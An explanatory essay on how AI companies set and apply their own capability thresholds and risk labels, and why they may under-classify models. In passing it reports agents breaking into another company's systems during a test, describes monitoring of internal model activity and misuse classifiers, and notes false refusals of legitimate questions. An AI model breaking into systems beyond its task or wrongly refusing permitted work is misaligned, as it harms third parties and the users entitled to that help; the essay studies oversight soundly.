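# Self-defined capability thresholds and the incentive to under-classify AI models

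## How a test result becomes a risk label, and what the label costs

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies that list dangerous abilities a future model might have and the safeguards the company will adopt if it has them. The names of these policies vary, but "safety framework" is a general term for all of them. The best known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for its Claude models, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for the models behind ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic put the first version of its policy into effect that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write such policies, and that four more joined later. It counts twelve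 published policies as of December 2025.

Nine of those twelve contain capability thresholds. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which the company must apply stronger safeguards, such as the point at which a chatbot could seriously help an amateur make a biological weapon. The company compares its new models with the thresholds and assigns each a risk label such as "High" or "ASL-3". The same company sets the thresholds, designs the tests and decides whether a model has crossed them. Lawmakers have so far built on that arrangement. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define their own risk tiers.

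A higher risk label places more demands on the company. Critics argue that companies therefore have a reason to under-classify, which means giving a model a lower label than the evidence supports, whether or not anyone intends it. Judging this claim requires knowing how a company turns a test score into a label and what it must do once the label applies.

### From a threat to a decision

Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, is a convenient example of the process because the company explained its decision in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

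The process begins with a threat model, a description of who might do harm and how. Anthropic considered a person or small group with something like an undergraduate science degree trying to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Specialists from Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and elsewhere told Anthropic that such projects demand considerable knowledge and skill, fail easily, and often have one or more steps where most attempts would get stuck. An AI model would help mainly through repeated conversations over a long period, and Anthropic was not worried about it giving out information anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin. Anthropic did not publish its specific threat models, to avoid encouraging misuse. This was a sensible precaution, but it makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the later tests fit the threat.

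A model would cross Anthropic's threshold if it could "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical education in obtaining, making or using such weapons. The classification depends on the word "significantly", which the definition doesn't quantify. It refers to uplift, which is how much a model improves a malicious actor's chance of success over what it would be without the model. If one amateur team in twenty could complete some laboratory procedure with a search engine, and three in twenty could with the model, the uplift is ten percentage points. The result depends on which tools the actor is assumed to have without the model. OpenAI compares its novices with people who have unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's baseline is a hypothetical world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing a year keeps the baseline from rising with every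 release.

Testing such a threshold directly would mean letting amateurs try to build a weapon, so testers use indirect tests. For Claude Opus 4, these included tasks on acquiring a virus and red-teaming sessions, in which experts probed the model for dangerous help. OpenAI describes a similar procedure in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document that covers its duties under Californian and European law and overlaps with its Preparedness Framework. It first runs automated tests, with score levels set beforehand to signal that a model may have reached a threshold. It then looks at further evidence, such as expert red-teaming and more laborious evaluations by third parties.

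A low score on these proxy tests is strong evidence against danger, because a model that cannot answer questions about routine laboratory work is unlikely to coach an amateur through it. A high score is much weaker evidence of danger, because a model can know the answers and still be of little use to someone doing the work. OpenAI accepts that some of its tests can help show that a model is below a threshold, but that none of those tests can establish by itself that the model has crossed it.

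However, a low score is good evidence of low capability only if the testers got the model's best work out of it. Elicitation is the effort to do this, through tools, prompts, time or further training. In the October 2024 entry of its policy changelog, Anthropic (2026) says that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing before it answers, or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. Still, weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, never more dangerous. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do.

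Someone then has to weigh the evidence. The company usually wants a rule-out, a judgement that the evidence shows the model to be below the threshold. Anthropic found Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the predecessor of Claude Opus 4, far enough below the weapons threshold to release under its lighter ASL-2 safeguards. Rule-outs become harder as models improve, partly because tests saturate, meaning that models score so high that the tests can no longer show them to be below a threshold. If human experts average 60 per cent on a laboratory quiz and the last two models both scored 95, the quiz will hardly help to rule anything out, whatever the next model scores.

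Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the weapons tests, and some outside red-teamers told Anthropic that it behaved differently in kind from any model they had tested. These findings did not prove that the model had crossed the threshold, but Anthropic could not rule this out, so it adopted the ASL-3 safeguards while it continued evaluating and reserved the right to drop them later. This is a precautionary label, a higher label that a company adopts because it cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI has a similar practice. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out its top cyber label for Astra, a model it had not yet released.

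Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, internal experts assess the risks and draft a report, which colleagues criticise. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then make the "ultimate determination" before informing the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only where the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose.

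At OpenAI, a group of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the group may advise release, or ask for more testing or stronger protections. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. So at both companies, executives usually make the final decision.

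### The labels

Anthropic's labels are confusing. "ASL" stands for AI Safety Level. Since October 2024 it has meant a package of safeguards, but before that it could also mean the model that needed them. CB-1, CB-2 and AI R&D-4 are levels of ability. The current policy doesn't use the codes for the two weapons thresholds, and instead calls them "non-novel" and "novel" chemical and biological weapons production. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, links CB-2 to the novel-weapons threshold, so by the same numbering CB-1 is the non-novel one. AI R&D-4 comes from the policy Anthropic used until February 2026.

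| Label | Plain meaning | Who decides | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 (Anthropic) | Safeguards against weapons misuse by people with basic training, and against theft of the model by non-state attackers | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Misuse classifiers, vetted access, monitoring, tighter security |
| ASL-4 (Anthropic) | The more stringent package above ASL-3 | The same two officers | No fixed list of controls under the current policy |
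| CB-1 (Anthropic) | The model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons of a known kind, with catastrophic potential | The same two officers | ASL-3 protections or better |
| CB-2 (Anthropic) | The model can replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon | The same two officers | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for more kinds of use; advice to policymakers on the worst threats |
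| AI R&D-4 (Anthropic) | The model can fully automate entry-level AI research work | The same two officers | A written case on how Anthropic has reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own |
| High (OpenAI) | The model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Safeguards before release; security controls during development |
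| Critical (OpenAI) | The model brings a meaningful risk of a new route to severe harm, without precedent | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Safeguards during development as well, whatever the plans for release |
| Critical Capability Levels (Google DeepMind) | Levels of ability at which a model, without mitigation, may pose a heightened risk of severe harm | Google DeepMind, internally | Security for the model and limits on its deployment |

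The general definitions are made more specific for each field. In biology, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to suitable equipment and complete all the engineering work on a regulated or novel biological threat without a human. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework repeats these definitions almost word for word as Tier 2 and Tier 3. Google DeepMind's first weapons level, as METR quotes it, covers uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" that leads to additional expected harm on a severe scale.

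Anthropic's current policy has two columns of safeguards, one for its own plans and one for what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that crosses CB-2, the industry column would probably require security at about "SL4", a level on a scale from the research institute RAND at which even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get hold of the model. The company column does not promise that level of security for CB-2, and Anthropic says plainly that it cannot commit to the industry column on its own.

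The current threshold for research automation is much higher than AI R&D-4. A model crosses it if it could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic will also count the threshold as crossed if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automated research. A model that crosses the threshold is classed as "highly capable", and Anthropic must then obtain an outside review if it redacts significant parts of its public risk report. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the threshold as a very high bar.

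### What a higher label costs

The burdens of a higher risk label include tighter security. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Anthropic's measures under ASL-3 include limits on how fast data can leave its systems, a rule that two people must authorise sensitive actions, and control over the software on staff computers. These measures cost money, and researchers who need the weights every day have to work within these restrictions.

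Misuse classifiers need extra computing power and can frustrate customers by blocking legitimate questions. Each classifier is a second language model that reads what users type and what the main model answers, and blocks the exchange if it looks dangerous. Anthropic trained its classifiers on artificial examples of three kinds of use: prohibited, permissible but sensitive, and plainly harmless. They run on live traffic, so the extra computing recurs with use. Anthropic's tests before launch suggested "only moderate compute overhead", but it gave no percentage. It was similarly general about false refusals. It called them inevitable, said it had reduced them significantly since the research phase, and expected them to affect a narrow range of traffic. Biologists are presumably the most likely to encounter them, as the first classifiers dealt only with biological weapons. Anthropic also pays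 outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and aims to fix such gaps within days or weeks.

Because the safeguards sometimes refuse legitimate requests, a laboratory with good reason to ask about dangerous pathogens can obtain an exemption from certain blocks. Anthropic first checks that the organisation is legitimate, has basic security, and has followed the usage rules in the past. Monitoring continues after the exemption is granted. This spares such customers a blanket ban, but the vetting slows business and requires staff.

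OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring its models during internal training and testing takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models use to generate their output, though the figure varies widely between workloads. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a fragment of text) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. For the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. The estimate does not cover screening customers' messages, so it does not show what figure Anthropic's "moderate" stands for.

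The link between the label and the added monitoring is unusually direct in this case. OpenAI already required the monitoring for training and evaluations with tools on its more capable models. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities, it extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools.

Delay may well be the label's largest cost, though it is hard to estimate in dollars. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" that summer, when it paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. The label does not account for all of this, because OpenAI cited both the Astra finding and a July incident in which its own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during a test.

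The highest risk labels can halt development. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve policies, including those of all three companies in the table. OpenAI's Critical label means that a model needs safeguards during development, so work on it has to wait if they are not ready. Anthropic used to promise not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February 2026, commits it to delay only "highly capable" models, and only in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, and the commitment lapses if it loses that lead. The second is when all competitors with such models can make a strong argument that they have contained the risk, in which case Anthropic must match them before continuing. In other situations, Anthropic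 is still free to pause and says it would strongly consider doing so.

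## Why self-set thresholds could produce labels that are too low

Different critics supply different parts of the case against letting companies classify their own models. Put together, it has five premises:

1. The company that builds a model also words the capability threshold, runs the tests and assigns the label.
2. A higher label costs the company money, time or the freedom to continue.
3. If the label is too low, most of the resulting harm falls on other people.
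4. The evidence usually leaves room for more than one defensible label.
5. People who have to settle a doubtful question tend to settle it in the way that suits them, often without noticing.

Therefore, unless an outsider checks the decision, companies will give models labels that are too low more often than labels that are too high.

Self-set thresholds could tend to produce labels that are too low even if most labels are right. The Midas Project, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, objects that companies write the standards and then grade themselves against them. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, point out that makers of food and medicines are not allowed to be the sole judges of whether their products are safe.

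*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the clearest account of the incentive. It discusses risk thresholds, which limit the probability and severity of harm directly, whereas capability thresholds limit what a model can do. If a high risk estimate can block a release, the company has a reason to produce a low one, and the uncertainty of the estimate lets it do so with a "veneer of plausibility". The argument is weaker for capability thresholds, because tests of ability are less uncertain than estimates of harm. The paper also warns against having no threshold, since a company could then argue in hindsight that whatever risk it found was acceptable. Setting the threshold beforehand prevents this, but it gives the company more reason to bias the measurement downward.

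Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, is concerned with false negatives, which are dangerous models that receive a low classification. She attributes them to developers who consider too few threats, or who assess each model alone when several models together could cause harm. Developers could make either mistake in good faith. She wants them held accountable for such mistakes, and suggests tying financial obligations to the accuracy of their classifications.

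*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* examines five companies' frameworks. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, who wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) but speak only for themselves, object that the frameworks treat what a company has measured as what a model can do. Google DeepMind, for example, describes safeguards for models that "pose" severe risks, when it can only apply them to models it has assessed as posing such risks. They suspect that companies express this confidence for commercial reasons, because an honest estimate of the total risk would discourage investors and alarm policymakers. They also think superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster, but their point that assessments can miss severe risks does not depend on that view.

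Many specialists share the general worry. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), 166 experts rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set averaged 1.54, the second-highest score in the survey, and the statement that companies may downplay risks to stay below a risk threshold, intentionally or not, averaged 1.44. The proposal that companies alone should set thresholds scored lowest, at −1.43. However, it is easy to agree that something "can" or "may" happen, and the survey did not ask how often it does. The experts also mildly favoured letting companies assess their own models (0.79), although they preferred accredited third parties (1.28).

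According to GovAI, Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 partly because the old version created perverse incentives. Declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. The stated reason for the rewrite suggests that Anthropic itself saw the incentive as real, though it doesn't show that the company acted on it.

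### A model of the decision

Suppose a high label would cost a company 50 million dollars in safeguards and delay. If it chooses the low label and the model turns out to be dangerous, it loses 200 million in lawsuits and lost business. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous. The low label has an expected cost of 200*p* million, while the high label costs 50 million whatever happens. The low label is therefore cheaper for the company when

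200*p* < 50, or *p* < 0.25.

A company that counts only its own money will prefer the low label until the chance of danger exceeds 25 per cent. If the wrong low label would do 5 billion dollars of harm in total, including the company's own loss, someone who counted all of the harm would compare 5,000*p* with 50 and want the high label once the chance exceeded 1 per cent. When a model's chance of danger is between 1 and 25 per cent, the company would therefore prefer the low label even though the high label would be better for the public.

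The figures are invented, but the cutoff is always the cost of the high label divided by the cost of a wrong low one. If only half of wrong low labels were discovered, the company's expected loss would halve and its cutoff would rise to 50 per cent. Kasirzadeh's financial obligations would instead lower the cutoff. A penalty that raised the company's loss to 1 billion dollars would lower it to 5 per cent.

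The model assumes that the high label prevents all the harm, and it ignores customers who lose a useful service. If their loss came to 100 million dollars, the public cutoff would be 3 per cent instead of 1. The model also leaves out any concern the company's leaders have for other people's safety. Defenders of the policies would want to add that concern, which would lower the company's cutoff.

A label can be too low even if nobody lies. Suppose the company's analysts honestly put the chance of danger at 10 per cent. They can truthfully report that the model is probably safe, and the chief executive can truthfully repeat it. The company then assigns the low label because it tolerates more doubt than the public standard, under which the chance of danger is ten times too high. Collman and colleagues found that none of the five frameworks provided for assigning probabilities, so when a company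 rules out a dangerous capability, readers cannot tell whether it would have accepted a 1 per cent chance of error or a 25 per cent chance.

Repeating tests can also lower the label if the company repeats only those with alarming results. Suppose a test flags a dangerous model 70 per cent of the time. If the team repeats the test after every alarm and acts only when the second run agrees, it will flag a dangerous model 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7), assuming the runs are independent. Repeating a surprising result is good scientific practice, but to avoid this bias the team would have to repeat reassuring results as well. Collman and colleagues saw a similar imbalance in OpenAI's 2023 framework, which let the company investigate and overrule a false alarm but gave it no way to detect a missed danger.

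Who is on the staff may matter too. Collman and colleagues mention an "exodus of the most concerned" as one sign of commercial pressure. If the most worried people leave, those who remain can all give their sincere opinion and still produce a lower estimate than the original team would have. Collman and colleagues don't claim to know what mixture of honest mistakes, habit, motivated reasoning and cynicism caused the gaps they describe.

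### Seven points of discretion

A company uses its judgement when it words the threshold, chooses the tests, elicits the model's performance, sets the pass mark, combines the evidence, interprets the duties attached to the label, and decides whether to amend the policy.

The wording of a threshold determines which test results would cross it. Anthropic's first policy, which Kasirzadeh analysed, defined a catastrophe by examples such as thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by an AI model. She observes that a company could argue for a higher number of deaths and so obtain a lower classification. The word "directly" also excludes disasters to which a model only contributed. Vague wording leaves the company to decide what the threshold means when it already has a finished model and a release date. In its 2026 announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy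 v3*, Anthropic admitted that it had found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated".

A company chooses its tests based on the dangers it has thought of. In an example from Collman and colleagues, a model might enable someone to make an engineered pathogen because it knows enough practical biology, can learn any skill it lacks, or can plan and delegate a long project. A company that tests only for biological knowledge could miss the other two routes. Experts have not settled which threats to test for, and participants in a survey by Schuett and colleagues agreed that this makes capability thresholds hard to set (1.06).

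Elicitation can greatly change a model's measured capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited 5 per cent of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software and tools through which a model works, and it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. A company that stopped after the first test would have reported an honest figure that was far too low.

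Barnett and Thiergart conclude that even more thorough testing cannot establish an upper bound on a model's ability. This is a problem for companies, because ruling out a capability means claiming an upper bound. They allow an exception in principle for misuse by humans, where testers only have to get more out of the model than an attacker could, but they think current tests don't meet that standard. The company decides when its testers have tried hard enough, and further effort costs money and can only raise the score.

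Someone also has to decide which score would be alarming. A company that sets this threshold beforehand cannot move it to fit the result, but outsiders can check this only if the company publishes the threshold. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Google DeepMind concluded that its models lacked dangerous cyber abilities without saying what its thresholds were or what would change its mind. The post grants that the models' low scores suggest the conclusion was right. It is more critical of Anthropic, which reported that Claude Opus 4 did better than its predecessor on three simulated networks. The predecessor had already passed two of the three, yet Anthropic ruled out dangerous cyber abilities with reasoning that the post calls very unclear.

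Even with good tests and fixed pass marks, the label depends on how the company combines the results. Suppose it runs five independent tests, each of which flags a dangerous model 70 per cent of the time. If the company assigns the high label only when all five tests flag the model, it catches a dangerous model 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). If one flag is enough, it catches a dangerous model 99.8 per cent of the time, because the probability that all five tests miss it is 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.002. The table also shows a middle rule and the rate of false alarms, assuming each test wrongly flags a harmless model 10 per cent of the time.

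| Rule for assigning the high label | Chance that a dangerous model gets it | Chance that a harmless model gets it |
|---|---|---|
| All five tests trigger | 17% | 0.001% |
| At least three trigger | 84% | 0.9% |
| Any one triggers | 99.8% | 41% |

The strictest rule would give a high label to 41 per cent of harmless models, so a company can have a good reason for rejecting it. How lenient the rule should be depends on how much harm comes from labelling a harmless model high compared with labelling a dangerous one low, and that comparison is different for the company and the public. Real tests also overlap. If all five always succeeded or failed together, every rule would catch 70 per cent of dangerous models, so the choice of rule matters most when the tests measure different things. In practice, companies use judgement to weigh the results, so outsiders can't easily tell which rule a decision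 comes closest to.

The company must then interpret the duties that come with the label. OpenAI's 2023 framework restricted development of models at its highest risk level, but made an exception for "safety-enhancing" work. Collman and colleagues object that OpenAI itself would decide what counts as such work. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes another kind of exception, which lets a company weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. The company has to judge how capable the competitor's model is and how good its safeguards are, and it can easily get this wrong. Even when the label is correct, a company that interprets its duties leniently can get much of the relief that a lower label would bring.

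Finally, the company can amend the policy. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists revisions in October 2024, March 2025 and May 2025, before the rewrite of February 2026. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, reports that Anthropic added an exclusion to its security standard just before it had to meet that standard, "presumably" because it couldn't meet the old version. Some readers of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong forum post about the 2026 rewrite, drew a broader conclusion. One commented that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time.

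Small biases at these points can compound. If each of the seven choices left one in ten of the remaining dangerous models without the safeguards they need, only 48 per cent of dangerous models (0.9⁷) would have adequate safeguards, even though each choice looks like a minor matter of judgement.

### What the argument predicts

If companies respond to these incentives, their behaviour should change with the burden the higher label imposes. The predictions below are inferences from this model of incentives, though Anthropic's remarks about its old policy support some of them.

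Suppose the company has already built the safeguards, so the high label would cost it only another 5 million dollars. Its cutoff falls from 25 per cent to 2.5 per cent, and it will adopt the label on slight evidence. Now suppose the safeguards don't exist and the policy requires a halt that would cost 500 million dollars. The company would lose only 200 million from a wrong low label, so that label is cheaper even if the model is certain to be dangerous. We should therefore expect precautionary high labels where safeguards already exist, and strained rule-outs where the next safeguards are missing or the policy requires a halt. A rule-out is strained if the company accepts weaker evidence for it than it required before, for example by relying on opinion once its tests have saturated.

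The designers of the policies wanted crossing a threshold to have consequences. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023 and later led the work on Anthropic's rewrite, says one goal was to create "forcing functions". A company that could not safely train its next model without certain protections would try very hard to have them ready. A company that has them ready can accept the higher label with little disruption, but the same rule gives a company that falls behind a reason to find that its model has not reached the threshold.

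An honest company could show much of the same pattern. It would build safeguards first for the dangers it expected soonest, and it would rule out the higher thresholds more often because models really are further from them. The incentive is the more likely explanation if a company demands stronger evidence when a crossing would have more burdensome consequences. For example, it might say it cannot rule out a crossing at one threshold but dismiss equally strong evidence at another that would force it to stop. If the incentive affects labels, a company should also become readier to declare a crossing after it has removed the burdensome duties attached to it.

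### What would count as evidence of capture

Capture here means that the company's commercial interest determines the label in place of the evidence. A low label by itself is very weak evidence of capture, because honest and captured companies will both give low labels to harmless models, and most models may be harmless. Suppose that 90 out of 100 models are below a threshold and that neither company ever raises a false alarm. If the honest company catches eight of the ten dangerous models and the captured one catches two, the honest company issues 92 low labels and the captured company issues 98. An observer who starts out thinking that a company is equally likely to be honest or captured should, after seeing one low label, raise the probability of capture from 50 to only about 52 per cent.

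In this example, a high label would be better evidence of honesty than a low one, since the honest company issues eight high labels and the captured company issues two. But it would be much weaker evidence if a high label placed little burden on the company, because a captured company would then adopt it too. The absence of a disaster doesn't show that a low label was correct, because a company can misjudge a dangerous model and be lucky that nobody misuses it.

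Better evidence would come from how the company reached its decision, including whether it changed the rules after seeing the results. Suppose it raises the threshold from 60 to 80 after its model has scored 70. It may have found a real flaw in the test, since flaws often appear only when a capable model takes it. It would then help to know whether the company looks as hard for flaws after a reassuring score. Dated versions of the policy and the test plan would help establish the order of events.

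Misreporting results would be more serious, whether the company published a wrong figure or left out tests that went badly. A single error could be careless, but careless errors should sometimes make a model look more dangerous than it is. So a run of errors that all favour the lower label would be hard to explain without some kind of bias. Outsiders can rarely check a published report against the raw results, but employees may be able to. GovAI notes that under Anthropic's current policy, the company shares unredacted risk reports with staff who have regular clearance, and staff can report possible violations anonymously.

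The judgement of outside reviewers also matters, provided they have seen the unpublished evidence and don't depend on the company for their income. A reviewer's conclusion that the model has crossed the threshold is stronger evidence of under-classification than a finding that the company's reasoning is thin. Experts can disagree in good faith about a borderline case, so a single dissent is weak evidence. If several independent reviewers rejected the company's conclusion that the same model was below the threshold, that would be hard for the company to rebut.

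Internal documents are the strongest evidence of motive. A message from an executive asking for a lower label to save a launch date would be nearly conclusive. Notes showing that staff discussed the launch date and evidence of the model's capabilities at the same meeting would prove much less, because a company has to plan its releases whatever the label. Such documents usually become public only through a lawsuit, an official investigation or a whistleblower.

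## What defenders of the policies answer

Anthropic's old policy would have required it to pause or slow down unilaterally if a model crossed the upper thresholds. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, company insider Holden Karnofsky recalls that as Anthropic prepared for those thresholds, he felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls.

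Defenders of the policies can hardly deny that the incentive exists, so they argue that something offsets it or that any other arrangement would work worse for now.

### The knowledge is inside the companies

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, Karnofsky (2024) defended voluntary policies as a way to learn. He wrote the paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and disclosed in it that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025.

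Karnofsky's argument starts from how little anyone knew about testing for dangerous abilities. Most testers just quiz the model. Nobody can let novices build a real weapon, but testers could have them do similar laboratory work on a harmless pathogen, which is slow and expensive. Testers could also let novices consult a human expert playing a future AI model, see where the expert helps most, and turn the conversations into quick automated tests. Someone has to find out by trial and error which cheap tests can replace the expensive ones, and Karnofsky thought voluntary policies might be the fastest way to do it.

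Good tests also need access that outsiders with ordinary accounts don't have. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, recommends testing versions of a model that rarely refuse requests, since a refusal can hide an ability. It also advises testers to work closely with the staff who handle the last stages of the model's training and know how to get its best performance.

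Regulators have the same difficulty. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei explains that the company at first asked lawmakers only for transparency because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take. Detailed rules written then could have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers.

The companies' own early policies were vague too, and Karnofsky's *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) defends them as first versions of a product. American nuclear regulators can put numbers on risk because they study a limited set of accidents that damage a reactor core. AI risks are broader and less well understood, and a mature science of them could take decades. Karnofsky would rather companies publish imperfect policies and revise them, as Google DeepMind proposed to do when it called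 its framework "exploratory". He suggests that critics judge a framework less by its lack of rigour than by how often the company revises it and whether the company settles the questions it left open.

Defenders accept that the company sets the thresholds, runs the tests and assigns the label, and they give a reason for it. That reason explains why company staff should help write and run the tests, but not why the company should also choose the label, since it could give outsiders the low-refusal model and its best elicitation methods. Outsiders also bring specialist expertise and think of new ways to probe a model, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). They would still face the same weak science, and a researcher at Redwood Research, a non-profit, told NPR that test results may mean little outside the test setting.

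Neither Karnofsky nor Amodei wants companies to keep classifying their own models indefinitely. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that AI developers should be "regulated more strictly than how they would regulate themselves". Amodei now wants the law to require testing of the most powerful models by qualified third parties, and wants the government to have the power to block their release.

The appeal to revision has a different weakness, because a company can loosen a policy as well as tighten it. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader said people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned, not to remove the promise to pause. Karnofsky answered that other projects of his had changed almost beyond recognition, and that he would never have agreed to change only the details. That is a fair account of how new ventures go, but a critic can't tell from the number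 of revisions whether the policy is getting better.

### Reasons to choose the high label

Defenders also dispute that a high label hurts the company more than a low one, because they think critics underrate the harm a wrong low label could do to the company. It could face lawsuits, worried employees could object or leave, and businesses that have built products on the model would not want it withdrawn after an accident.

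Reputation matters even without an accident. Karnofsky says the policies always relied on companies finding it embarrassing to miss a standard they had set in public, not on ironclad promises. His example involves Anthropic's published report on its ASL-3 safeguards. When staff discussed loosening a classifier or exempting a customer, someone would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

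In the model of the company's decision, these considerations raise the cost of a wrong low label. If that cost rose from 200 million dollars to 500 million, the company would choose the high label once the chance of danger exceeded 10 per cent instead of 25. That is an improvement, but 10 per cent is still far above the public cutoff of 1 per cent, and the improvement shrinks if few wrong labels are discovered.

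Some failures certainly harm AI developers. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the Hugging Face break-in the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But that incident had an identifiable victim and culprit. If a chatbot gave a would-be poisoner useful advice over several months, investigators might never connect the crime with the model, let alone with a decision about how to classify it.

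The evidence that staff act as a deterrent is mixed. The Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon drew a great deal of attention to the risks when he resigned in September 2026 and publicly called for a pause. But Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) reports that the companies saw his post as an opportunity to highlight their own safety work. A resignation does little to deter an employer that can use it this way.

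Employees who stay can act as a check by objecting internally or talking to outside evaluators, if they feel free to. In October, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If they were, the dismissals weakened this check, whatever the reason for them.

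Companies can also try to shield testers from commercial pressure, which addresses the premise that people settle doubtful questions in their own favor. The Frontier Model Forum reports that most developers separate their assessment teams from the teams that build the models. Some write down their tests and scoring rules in advance. The report also recommends separating testers from decision-makers, so that technical experts are not "directly subject to project pressures", while giving decision-makers the standing to balance "competing organizational priorities". This separation protects the test results, but the person who classifies the model still has to consider the launch.

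The policies may have done more good by making it easier for companies to give a model the high label. Karnofsky credits Anthropic's policy with making its models harder to jailbreak (trick into breaking their rules). Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy required that kind of protection, and the published goal helped bring together departments that had other work. Anthropic had the ASL-3 safeguards ready by the time a model needed them.

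This works only if the company can build the safeguards in time. As many people understood the old policy, the upper thresholds required protection against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought models might well reach those thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without a pause that could last for years. He felt the "enormous" pressure in this situation. Anthropic's reputation, employees and legal exposure were already acting as checks, but by his account they did not eliminate it. Describing this pressure helped his argument for removing the pause commitment, but an employee has little reason to invent a bias in his own company's risk assessments.

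### Tests that trigger early

Defenders can accept every premise of the critics' argument and still reject the conclusion if the tests flag a model well before it becomes dangerous. The gap between the point where tests flag a model and the point where it is dangerous is called a safety buffer. Karnofsky recommends one, and the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to send doubtful models for further assessment, because missing a harmful ability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

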